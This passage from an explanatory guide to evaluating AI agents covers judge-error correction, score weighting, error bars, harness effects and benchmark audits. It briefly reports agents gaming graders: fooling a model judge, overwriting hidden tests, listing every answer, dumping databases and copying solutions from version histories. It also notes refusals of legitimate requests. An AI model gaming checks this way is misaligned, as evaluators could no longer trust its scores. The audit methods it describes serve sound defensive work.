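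√[q(1 − q)/N + p²s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − p)²c(1 − c)/n₀] / (s + c − 1),

where q is the observed pass rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity.

Suppose that the assistant attempts each of the 50 invented research tasks ten times, and the judge passes 60% of the 500 reports. If the reports are independent, that pass rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Correcting it with error rates from 50 good and 50 bad reports raises the standard error to 7.4 points. Having the judge grade more reports barely helps, because the standard error could never fall below 6.5 points without more expert grades. (Reports on the same task tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger.)

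The problem grows as the judge becomes less accurate. If the judge were right only 60% of the time on both good and bad work, the denominator would be 0.2, which would multiply any error in the observed pass rate by five. If sensitivity and specificity added to 1, the judge would pass good and bad work equally often, and no correction could recover the true rate. The formula can also give an impossible result, such as a negative share of good work. This may happen by chance in a small sample, or because the error rates were measured on a different kind of work.

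Experts could instead have graded 100 of the assistant's new reports and ignored the judge. If they passed half, the standard error would be √(0.25/100), or 5 points, which is smaller than 7.4. The correction saves money only if the evaluator reuses the same error rates for many agents, and the example of the persuasive agent shows why that is risky.

### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a small random sample of expert grades with the judge's grades on everything else. It doesn't require the judge to have the same error rates for every agent, because each agent has its own expert sample. Counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0,

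estimate = judge's average on the other reports + average of (expert grade − judge's grade) on the reports that both graded.

The first part uses the many cheap grades, and the second part measures how far off the judge's grades are for this agent.

In the invented example, experts grade 100 of the assistant's 500 reports, two chosen at random from each task. The judge passes 60% of the other 400. Of the 100 that both grade, the judge passes 60 and the experts pass 50, as in the first table. The estimate is 60% + (50% − 60%) = 50%. For the persuasive agent, the judge would pass 60% and the experts about 25%, so the estimate would be about 25%. The evaluator wouldn't need to know in advance that this agent was good at fooling the judge.

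The standard error has a part for each set of reports. The variance of the judge's grades is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The expert and the judge differ on 20 of the 100 shared reports, and the variance of those differences is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. The standard error is therefore

√(0.24/400 + 0.19/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

That is no better than using the 100 expert grades alone, because this judge makes too many mistakes for its 400 extra grades to help in the simple version of the method.

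A refined version gives the judge less weight:

estimate = experts' average + w × (judge's average on the other reports − judge's average on the shared reports).

A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In this example, a weight of 0.5 minimises the standard error, reducing it to 4.2 points. The evaluator would have needed about 143 expert grades to do as well without the judge. With a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, even the simple version would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, equivalent to using 222 expert grades alone.

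These gains depend on experts grading a random sample of the agent's own work. If they graded only the shortest reports, or reports from last month's version of the agent, the second part of the formula would measure the wrong error. The evaluator also has to keep the judge's model, instructions and rubric the same for both sets of reports.

### When the experts disagree

The calculations so far assume that every report has a single correct verdict. But experts often disagree, as the HealthBench physicians did, so some of the judge's apparent errors will be on reports where either verdict is reasonable.

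The easiest remedy is to have the experts discuss their disagreements. For *TASTE*, four researchers scored each set of proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between the two pairs, so two people couldn't raise it just by persuading each other. Counting only strong preferences, agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% afterwards. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because somebody had misread the proposal.

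The 68% figure reflects both the discussion and the restriction to strong preferences, and it isn't clear how much each contributed. The researchers reached 77% by also keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Excluding closer pairs makes sense for a test of judgement, which needs answers that most experts would accept. It would be a mistake when measuring the judge for the invented suite, because the assistant will produce plenty of borderline work and a judge tested only on clear cases would appear more accurate than it is.

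The evaluator should keep the experts' original grades, because these show how much the experts disagreed before they talked. If a disagreement shows that the rubric is missing a requirement, the evaluator should add it and have the judge and the experts regrade the affected outputs.

Analysts will still disagree on some reports after discussing them. Suppose two analysts both pass 40 of 100 reports, both fail 40 and split on 20. Prediction-powered inference can use the average of their grades, counting each split as 0.5. The result estimates how often an analyst would pass the assistant's work, which is reasonable to report. Sensitivity and specificity require a single pass or fail grade for each report, so the evaluator can calculate them twice, once with every split counted as a pass and once with every split counted as a fail.

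On those 100 reports, the share of good work could be from 40% to 60%, depending on how the evaluator counts the reports on which the two analysts disagree. Grading more reports would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't narrow that range if the analysts still disagreed on a fifth of them. If one analyst requires a source for every figure and the other requires one only for each main claim, the evaluator has to decide which standard the suite will use.

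## Adding up scores across unlike domains

The invented suite produces results in different units. A calendar task ends in a pass or a fail, while a model judge might score a cover letter from 0 to 10. A pass rate of 70% and a score of 7 out of 10 mean different things, even though they are easy to average. If a letter needs at least an 8 to be worth sending, an agent whose ten letters all score 7 has written nothing usable. Another agent could average 7 by writing seven letters that score 10 and leaving three blank, for a score of 0 each.

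A total makes more sense if every domain counts the same thing. For each domain, the evaluator can decide what result a user would accept and calculate the share of tasks that meet that standard. This method treats a letter that just misses the standard the same as a blank page, so the average scores are worth publishing too. Experts should set the standard, since the three model judges that Brueckner and colleagues used accepted from 22% to 49% of the same runs.

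The other option is to rescale the scores. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company does this for AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that produces Elo ratings. The company subtracts 500 from each rating, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is then worth 0.05. Dividing by 1,000 would make the same lead worth 0.10, and the office work gives no basis for choosing one divisor over the other.

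### Choosing the weights

Suppose that two agents achieve these success rates on the invented suite:

| Domain | Share of use | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet analysis | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Document drafting | 30% | 60% | 55% |
| Web research | 20% | 50% | 65% |
| Changes to files and calendars | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| **Total, weighted by use** | | **60.0%** | **57.5%** |
| **Total, equal weights** | | **55.0%** | **62.5%** |

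Agent A leads when domains are weighted by the testers' recorded use, but agent B leads when they are weighted equally. The use-weighted total estimates how often an agent would succeed at a request drawn at random from the testers' work. Equal weighting favours an agent that can handle every kind of work, but it doesn't reflect how any particular group uses agents.

A plain average over tasks weights each domain by its number of tasks, so an evaluator who publishes one has chosen weights, perhaps without noticing. If every domain has 50 tasks, the average weights them equally.

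Lv and colleagues write the use-weighted score for *RealClawBench* as

S(A) = Σ p(c) × [Σ V(b) / N(c)].

The outer sum runs over task categories, and p(c) is the estimated share of real sessions in category c. The inner sum runs over the N(c) tasks in that category, and V(b) is 1 if agent A passes task b and 0 if it fails.

The main leaderboard shows three averages instead of this score: one over tasks, one over five task types and one over 31 subtasks. The smallest subtasks have only two tasks and the largest has 27, so a task in one of the smallest counts 13.5 times as much in the subtask average as a task in the largest. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro trails Claude Opus 4.7 by 5.7 points on the task average but by only 2.9 on the subtask average. Giving rare work more weight can reveal weaknesses that common work hides, but here it also lets a handful of tasks change the overall score.

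Use weights are estimates too. In the invented example, B would lead by half a point if spreadsheets made up 35% of use and file changes 15%. An error of that size is quite possible, because the 600 sessions came from only 60 testers. Use weights also don't measure how important a task is. A deleted client meeting may do more harm than a clumsy paragraph, even if people ask for paragraphs three times as often.

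Ranking the agents within each domain and averaging the ranks avoids having to compare different units. But A and B would tie with two first places each, because A's 5-point lead in drafting counts as much as B's 40-point lead on file changes. The result also depends on which other agents are included. Suppose agent C scores 60%, 50%, 45% and 30%, below A in every domain. C beats B only on spreadsheets, but that moves B to third place there, so A now wins with an average rank of 1.5 to B's 1.75.

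The evaluator can also publish the four domain scores as a profile, without a total. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models' scores, gives the example of Mistral Large 4. Its total on Artificial Analysis's general index is 26.0, but it scores 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general tests. Brueckner and colleagues also argue against a single number for scientific agents. In their comparisons, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on seven of eight criteria, but Claude won 73% of the decided comparisons on tool use. (GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the judges, so its wins may be inflated.)

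A profile is the most informative of these options, and the evaluator should always publish one. But a company that wants one assistant for the whole office has to weigh the domains somehow. A use-weighted total is a reasonable default, provided the evaluator publishes the weights so that buyers can substitute their own.

### How certain the totals are

Each success rate in the example comes from 50 tasks, so the totals are uncertain. If w is a domain's weight, p its success rate and n its number of tasks, the standard error of a weighted total is

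√[Σ w²p(1 − p)/n].

This gives a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points for A's use-weighted score and about 3.8 for B's. If the two agents had attempted different tasks, the standard error of the 2.5-point gap between their scores would be √(3.7² + 3.8²), or 5.3 points, which is more than twice the gap.

Running both agents on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, because some tasks are hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends a paired method, which takes the difference between the agents on each task and calculates the standard error of those differences. Suppose both agents pass 22 of the 50 spreadsheet tasks, both fail 12, only A passes 13 and only B passes 3. A leads by 20 points. The standard error of that lead is 9.6 points if the two success rates are treated as independent, but √[(16/50 − 0.2²)/50], or 7.5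 points, with the paired method.

If the agents' results correlate about as strongly in the other domains (roughly 0.4), the standard error of the use-weighted gap falls from 5.3 to 4.1 points, and A's 2.5-point lead could still easily be due to chance. With equal weights, the standard error falls from 4.8 to 3.7 points, so B's 7.5-point lead is about two standard errors. The evidence that B is better across the four domains is therefore stronger than the evidence that A is better for these testers.

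These calculations assume the tasks are independent, but several may come from the same tester and use the same workbook. An agent that misreads the workbook once will probably misread it again, so five such tasks provide less evidence than five unrelated ones. Evaluators should treat the related tasks as a *cluster*. Miller's method adds the covariation between tasks in the same cluster to the usual variance. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

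Suppose the 50 spreadsheet tasks in the invented suite come from ten testers, with five tasks each, and results on tasks from the same tester have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is then 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be if the results were independent, and the standard error of A's 70% rises from 6.5 to 9.6 points. The same adjustment applies to the paired differences.

*evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that evaluators have mostly reported scores without error bars. The error bars that are reported may be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis that found the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines to be 40% to 60% too small.

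### Repeated trials

An agent's score also changes from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two harnesses. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used. An improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise if each task was run only once.

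Repeating each task reduces this noise, but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. With K trials per task, the variance of the average score is (1 + 2/K)/3 of its value with one trial. Four trials halve it, and no number of trials can cut it by more than two-thirds. A standard error of 3.7 points with one trial would fall to 2.6 with four and never go below 2.1. Evaluators should average the trials for each task before calculating the standard error, because four trials on each of 50 tasks are not 200 independent results.

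Repeated trials also show how reliable an agent is. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. The earlier figure of 42% for three successes in a row at 75% per trial holds only if the agent has the same chance of success on every task. An agent that always passes three-quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest also averages 75%, but its pass@3 and pass^3 are both 75%. The evaluator therefore has to estimate these rates for each task and then average them.

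In *RealClawBench*, DeepSeek V4 Pro had the highest pass@3 of the 14 models, at 76.2%, but averaged only 59.8% per trial. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 65.8% per trial but had a slightly lower pass@3, at 75.1%. If DeepSeek had a 59.8% chance of solving each task in any trial, its pass@3 would have been about 94%, so many of its failures must have been on tasks it rarely or never solves.

Anthropic recommends pass@k where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect consistency. One success is enough only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer can test three repairs and keep the one that works, but a manager with three different explanations of her sales can't easily tell which is right. For the office assistant, pass^k is usually more relevant. It is also a strict measure, since an agent that succeeds 75% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of only 24%.

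### One model in several harnesses

The largest differences in a score sometimes come from the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Harnesses built for a particular benchmark were usually more accurate than a general-purpose one, including in nine of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a set of software repairs, but the general-purpose harness was usually cheaper.

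Later results on CORE-Bench Hard show the effects of the harness and of faulty grading separately. The leaderboard's page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives the model 33.3% in the general-purpose harness and 42.2% in the benchmark's own. In Claude Code it scored 77.8%, and correcting the grading by hand raised that to 95.5%, according to the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page. Switching from the benchmark's own harness to Claude Code therefore added about 36 points, and regrading added about 18. But the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code and 51.1% in another harness, so Claude Code wasn't better for every model.

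*DuMateBench* tested every combination of five harnesses and four models on 200 tasks. These are the final scores, as percentages of full marks:

| Harness | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 81.5 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Hermes | 80.4 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 82.2 |
| Claude Code | 78.3 | 81.4 | 66.7 | 80.5 |
| OpenCode | 69.1 | 79.8 | 77.6 | 80.2 |
| OpenClaw | 78.0 | 58.2 | 72.5 | 78.9 |

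Claude Opus 4.8's scores span 27 points across the five harnesses. It is the best model in DuMate and Claude Code and the worst in OpenClaw. Most of the range comes from OpenClaw, since its other four scores lie within six points of one another. In OpenClaw it passed only 61% of the fixed checks, most of which test whether files exist and have the right format and content, so it probably often failed to deliver complete files. DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores vary by less than five points. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have almost the same average over the five harnesses (77.4 and 77.3), so the average does not show how differently they behave.

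Rankings depended on the harness in other comparisons too. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat a MiniMax model on a set of software repairs in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness, but lost to it in OpenCode. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, the effect of switching between Claude Code and Codex depended on both the model and the scientific field.

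A model's own vendor doesn't always provide its best harness. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the two products with METR's default harnesses by the length of task a model could complete. It found no advantage from using Claude Code with Opus 4.5 or Codex with GPT-5. But Opus 4.5 gained 36 points from Claude Code on CORE-Bench Hard, so the benefit evidently depends on the tasks as well.

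The machine an agent runs on can affect its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and least machine resources. An evaluator comparing models should therefore give them the same harness and machine. Testing each model again in its vendor's harness would show whether the shared harness puts it at a disadvantage.

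### Unfinished runs and refusals

When an agent runs out of time, the evaluator can score the run as zero or grade whatever the agent has left behind. *DuMateBench* grades the files as they stand after 30 minutes. In one run, an agent made 20 slides but spent its remaining time checking their layout and never exported them. Grading what is there seems fair, since a user who stopped waiting would find the same files.

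An evaluator can check how much a time limit matters by rescoring the runs as if under a different limit. *RealClawBench* stops each run after ten minutes. Lv and colleagues calculated average pass rates of 53.3% for a five-minute limit, 55.8% for ten minutes and 56.2% for fifteen. The top four models stayed in the same order. The fifteen-minute figure is probably a little low because the harness stopped some runs at ten minutes, but they calculate that those runs could add at most 2.4 points.

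Leaving out unfinished runs would usually inflate weak agents' scores. In *K-Bench*, 16.1% of runs ended before the agent had finished, often because the record of its work no longer fitted in the model's memory. Most of these runs came from two of the three lowest-ranked models, which had 65% and 53% of their runs cut short. Each of the top four models had at most 3.9% cut short. None of the unfinished runs satisfied a majority of the judges. If an agent finishes 60% of its tasks and succeeds on 80% of those, its users get what they want 48% of the time, so a score of 80% based only on finished runs would mislead them.

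Refused tasks raise a similar problem. Dropping them, as Brueckner and colleagues did, hides the refusals. Counting them as failures keeps the tasks in the suite, but gives an agent that does nothing the same score as one that causes harm. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. For the invented suite, the evaluator could count refusals of legitimate requests as failures and report the rates of refusals and harmful actions separately.

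Some scores reported for one model also include answers from a fallback model. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on its general index "with Opus 4.8 fallback". This setup may be close to what a customer receives, but the score reflects the performance of both models.

Tasks can also drop out for technical reasons. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models. With 23 tasks missing, a score of 70% could have been from about 67% to 71% on the full set. Many of the gaps between leading models are smaller than that range, so evaluators should always publish the number of tasks attempted.

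### Reporting cost

Combining cost and accuracy into one score would require a price for each point of accuracy, and users differ in what they would pay. A better approach is to show the two side by side and mark the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that no other agent matches or beats on both accuracy and cost. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests, the most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, two combinations of model and harness differed in accuracy by only two percentage points, but one cost $1,577 and the other $171.

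Evaluators can also report the cost per successful task. A full run of *RealClawBench* cost $46.54 with Claude Opus 4.7, which succeeded on 65.8% of tasks, and $11.87 with MiMo V2.5 Pro, which succeeded on 60.1%. That is about 25 cents and 7 cents per success, respectively. Using MiMo saves about $35 but leaves about 16 more failed tasks, so it is cheaper overall only if finding and repairing each extra failure costs less than about $2, or a few minutes of a person's time. Prices change quickly (o3's fell by 80% after its release), so it helps to publish token counts too.

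### General indices in 2026

Companies that rank models combine many benchmarks into one number. Version 5.0.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index uses nine evaluations in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Each category makes up 25% of the total, and the company assigns each evaluation its own weight within its category.

These weights have little to do with the number of tasks. A set of 40 hard physics problems counts for 10% of the index, while 657 office automation tasks count for 5%, so one physics problem has about 33 times the weight of one automation task. This weighting makes sense if the company considers physics reasoning more informative, but it also lets a few lucky answers affect the total more.

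The evaluations also define success differently. On the automation tasks, an agent gets partial credit for each objective it completes, but no credit if it breaks a rule. On a test about long documents, the score is the share of answers that meet every criterion. A one-point rise in the index could therefore reflect more finished work, fewer broken rules or better prose, and readers need the separate scores to tell which. The company describes the index as a useful synthesis that may not apply directly to every use.

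Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indices for single professions, which weight each capability by how often it appears in the profession's tasks. The finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to office projects and 25% to business knowledge. These indices are closer to the use-weighted total in the invented example. But the weights draw on a classification of work activities, and accountants may ask an agent for a different mix of work than they do themselves.

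## Auditing the suite for broken tasks and faulty grading

The totals in the previous section are valid only if agents can solve every task and the graders pass good work and fail bad work. An audit checks both conditions. The evaluator starts with runs whose correct score is known, then looks for tasks with odd results, reads transcripts, sends doubtful tasks to experts and publishes any faults found.

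### Runs with a known score

The evaluator first submits each task's reference solution to its grader. If a solution fails, then the solution, the grader or the environment is faulty. This check is worth repeating on the machines the agents will use, because a correct solution can run out of memory or time there. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports scores on only the 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that the group has validated on its own infrastructure.

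The next check is to run an agent that does nothing, which should score zero. Suppose six of the 50 file and calendar tasks in the invented suite ask for something the assistant ought to refuse, such as moving a meeting that the user isn't allowed to move. If the evaluator checks only that the calendar hasn't changed, the idle agent scores 12% in that domain. To fix this, the evaluator can also require a reply that explains the refusal.

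A third run uses an agent that lists every possible answer. It names all four regions when asked which one accounts for most of the fall in revenue. A grading program that searches the report for the correct name will pass this agent, so the task should require one answer in a specified place.

Work that is almost right is a harder test of a grader. *Veritas* (2026), which presents software for writing and auditing graders, removed one part of the reference solution from each of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. In 36 tasks, the incomplete solution still got full marks. Some of the missing parts may not have mattered much, but a third of the tasks is a large share. *Veritas* also ran test solutions on 82 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam* and found 27 whose graders accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one, even though that benchmark is meant to include only clearly gradable work.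 For the manager's sales task, the evaluator could change one quarterly total in the reference report and confirm that the report now fails.

Evaluators can apply these checks to single tests as well as whole tasks. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program they can run but not read. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, every test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. This removes tests that any program would pass, but a test that meets both conditions can still miss a subtle mistake.

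### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist includes many of these checks and covers task validity, outcome validity and reporting. They developed it from 17 widely used benchmarks, existing guidance and their own experience, then applied it to ten benchmarks. When the checklist indicated a fault, they ran experiments to measure its effect.

| Benchmark | Fault | Measured effect |
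|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible requests | A score of 38% for no work |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness overstated by about 31 percentage points |
| WebArena | Text matching ignores extra answers, and a model judge accepts empty ones | Performance overstated by 1.4% to 5.2% |
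| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the hidden tests | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Websites changed after release, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | One agent's score understated by 28 points |

τ-bench also had a few tasks that an agent could pass by printing the entire database, because the check only looked for a certain piece of text somewhere in the reply. Together with the impossible requests, these brought the airline score available without real work to 40%.

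The table mixes different kinds of effects. On τ-bench, an agent that correctly refuses an impossible request deserves to pass, so a competent agent's score may be inflated by much less than 38 points. The KernelBench figure is more worrying because it comes from re-examining code that an AI system had produced.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack web applications with known security holes. One attack works by making a database pause. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, but the command could appear there without having run, so the grader overstated performance by 32.5%. For another attack, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this part so consistently in trial runs that the researchers became suspicious and found that agents could contact the server directly, without going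 through the application. Blocking direct contact lowered success rates by 10%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, found that most of ten popular benchmark suites could give near-perfect scores to agents that did no work (*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*).

### Tasks that nobody solves and tasks that everybody solves

Once real agents have attempted the suite, the evaluator can look at the tasks they always or never solve. Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it in every one of many trials, such as 100. A handful of failures is much weaker evidence. If agents have a 10% chance of solving a task, four trials will all fail about 66% of the time, but 40 trials will all fail only about 1.5% of the time. A task is therefore suspect if four agents attempt it ten times each and never succeed.

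A task that every agent solves may be easy, but it may also contain its own answer or have a grader that accepts anything, as the grader for the forbidden-server attack in CVE-Bench nearly did. Zhu and colleagues also suggest looking for odd patterns. For example, an agent that passes only the difficult tasks may have found a shortcut.

Many faults don't push a task's pass rate to either extreme. If a lenient check passes half of the agents' wrong reports, the task will appear to be of ordinary difficulty. The evaluator has to read transcripts to find the fault.

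### Reading passes as well as failures

When an agent fails a task, the transcript should show what it got wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts 150 failed runs from five benchmarks into four groups: the agent failed, the grader rejected good work, the task was broken, or the record contained too little evidence to tell. The last label is useful because reviewers don't have to guess. If a transcript doesn't show whether the agent saved a file, the evaluator should record more next time.

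An audit that reads only failures can only raise the score. Suppose the hypothetical assistant passes 60 of 100 trials, and the evaluator finds that eight of the 40 failures were undeserved and corrects the score to 68%. If eight of the unread passes were also undeserved, the original 60% was correct and the audit made the score less accurate.

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) therefore instructs its auditing model to look for faults behind passes as well as failures, and not to report an agent's own mistakes as faults in the task. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the auditor first compares the instruction, the reference solution and the grader, and treats an agent's work only as one plausible reading of the task. Otherwise, a fluent but mistaken agent could convince the auditor that a fair task was unfair.

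Reading 20 passes and 20 failures from each domain in the invented suite would mean 160 transcripts, or 40 hours at 15 minutes each. If 10% of the passes in a domain were undeserved, a random 20 would include at least one about 88% of the time. The sample should come from all the agents, because this evaluator works for the company that makes the assistant, and reading only the assistant's failures would probably lead to repairs that favour it.

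### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Experts then review the tasks that look doubtful. Two audits by OpenAI show that such reviews can find many faults, even in a benchmark that experts have already checked.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts examine each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers judged about 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) faulty, which is 16% of the full 500. The real share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

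Overly strict tests affected 35.5% of the audited tasks. In one, users of a tool that draws diagrams of Python code asked for it to recognise type hints, which label the kind of data a program expects. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the request. If an agent adds the feature correctly but uses another name, the tests crash before checking whether the feature works.

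Another 18.8% had tests that were too broad. One task describes a single fault, that a function in the mathematics library SymPy misses zero as a solution to some equations. The original programmers had fixed three separate problems at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI audited tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that reject good work. The audit was a poor way to find tests that accept bad work, because agents usually pass tasks with such tests.

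### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 random tasks from the benchmark, done with Claude's help. The most common fault was that tests were too lenient. One task requires that users be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one, so neither checks this. Another task rejects a correct solution because its tests come from a version of the software in which "is not one of" had the same effect as "is one of".

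*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates OpenAI's own audit of the benchmark to July 2026, five months after the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286. Agents then investigated each flagged task several times, with access to its code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks, forming a view from the task, tests and reference solution before seeing the automatic analysis. They found 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the public tasks).

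The engineers also noticed lenient tests more often. They considered these the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both totals could be too low.

OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, doesn't appear to have answered publicly. In October 2026, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page still described how people had verified that the tests were relevant and gave consistent results, and it didn't mention the audit. Those checks could miss a test that requires a name the task doesn't state. A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter also reported getting no reply after raising the problem in the project's repository.

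### How a model can pass a broken task

By the time of the audit, the best pass rate on the public tasks had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The agents' review left 531 tasks that weren't broken, and the engineers' review left 482. Even if the model solved all of those, at least 56 of its passes must have been on broken tasks by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

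Lenient tests explain some of these passes, because an incomplete solution can satisfy them, but leniency can't easily explain every pass. The engineers named it as the main fault in about 69 tasks, so at least 36 of the 105 passes were on tasks with a different main fault.

A task with an overly strict test is unfair, but a model can still pass it. The model may guess the name the test requires from the project's conventions, remember it from training, or find the answer during the trial. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

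Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of unstated names in another benchmark, SWE-Milestone. When tests for part of a task depended on an unstated name or path, that part failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests barely changed the overall ranking but changed scores within individual projects. Faulty tests may therefore make scores misleading without changing rankings much, but Ding's result covers 35 runs on one benchmark, and the affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names.

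Excluding the broken tasks could raise or lower the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro. If the model passed all 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, it passed only 338 of the other 482, or 70%. If it passed only 105 of the broken ones, it passed all of the others. Nobody outside OpenAI can narrow this range because, as Ganhotra points out, the company didn't publish its verdict on each task. OpenAI had been more open in 2024, when *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced the release of the experts' annotations for every task they had reviewed.

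### Publishing known faults

Zhu and colleagues found that eight of the ten benchmarks they examined didn't acknowledge weaknesses in their design. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and what the makers did about leaks. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for any subset of tasks known to be cleaner than the rest.

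The invented evaluator can do this with little extra review. Suppose the earlier steps flag 40 of the 200 tasks, and experts judge 24 of them broken. The experts also review 40 of the other 160, chosen at random, and find two more. At that rate, about eight of the 160 unflagged tasks would be broken, bringing the estimate for the whole suite to 32, or 16%. With a sample of 40, the evaluator can't rule out 20 or more broken tasks among the unflagged ones. Without the random sample, the evaluator would have reported 24 and had no way to estimate how many broken tasks went unflagged.

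If the assistant passed 120 of the 200 tasks, including nine of the 26 known to be broken, its scores would be 60% on the full suite and 64% on the remaining 174 tasks. The evaluator should publish both scores, along with the verdict on each public task. For private tasks, the evaluator can publish only the number and type of faults.

### Repairing tasks

Maintainers should repair a task because it is faulty, not because an agent scored low on it. The next steps depend on what they changed, so it helps to keep every agent's finished files.

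| Fault | Repair | What to do with earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| The check rejects correct work | Accept the other valid results | Regrade every agent's saved files |
| The check accepts wrong work | Test the missing requirement | Regrade every agent's saved files |
| The instruction omits something the check requires | State it | Rerun every agent |
| The agent can reach the answer | Remove the answer | Rerun every agent |

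When a check requires something the instruction omits, the evaluator can sometimes drop the requirement from the check instead of adding it to the instruction. That is better if the user never asked for it, as with the Word format in the manager's sales task.

Adding too much detail to a task can make it easier and less like the original request. SWE-Bench Pro attaches a list of requirements to each task to prevent unfair tests. The LessWrong audit found that these lists often described parts of the original solution that no test covered. An agent that follows such a list has fewer design decisions to make.

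Every repair also needs a test. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which audits tasks from Terminal-Bench, has a separate agent run the reference solution, challenge the diagnosis and check that the proposed change fixes the underlying fault. The invented evaluator should also rerun the idle agent and the agent that lists every answer, because a check loosened to accept more correct reports may start accepting empty ones.

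### Version numbers

Any change that could alter a score needs a new version number, and every published score should include that number. In February 2026, Scale AI removed some outdated tests from its *SWE-Bench Pro* repository, including tests that required the year to be 2025. The repair was reasonable, but the project had no numbered releases, so two people could report "SWE-Bench Pro" scores from different sets of tests without knowing it.

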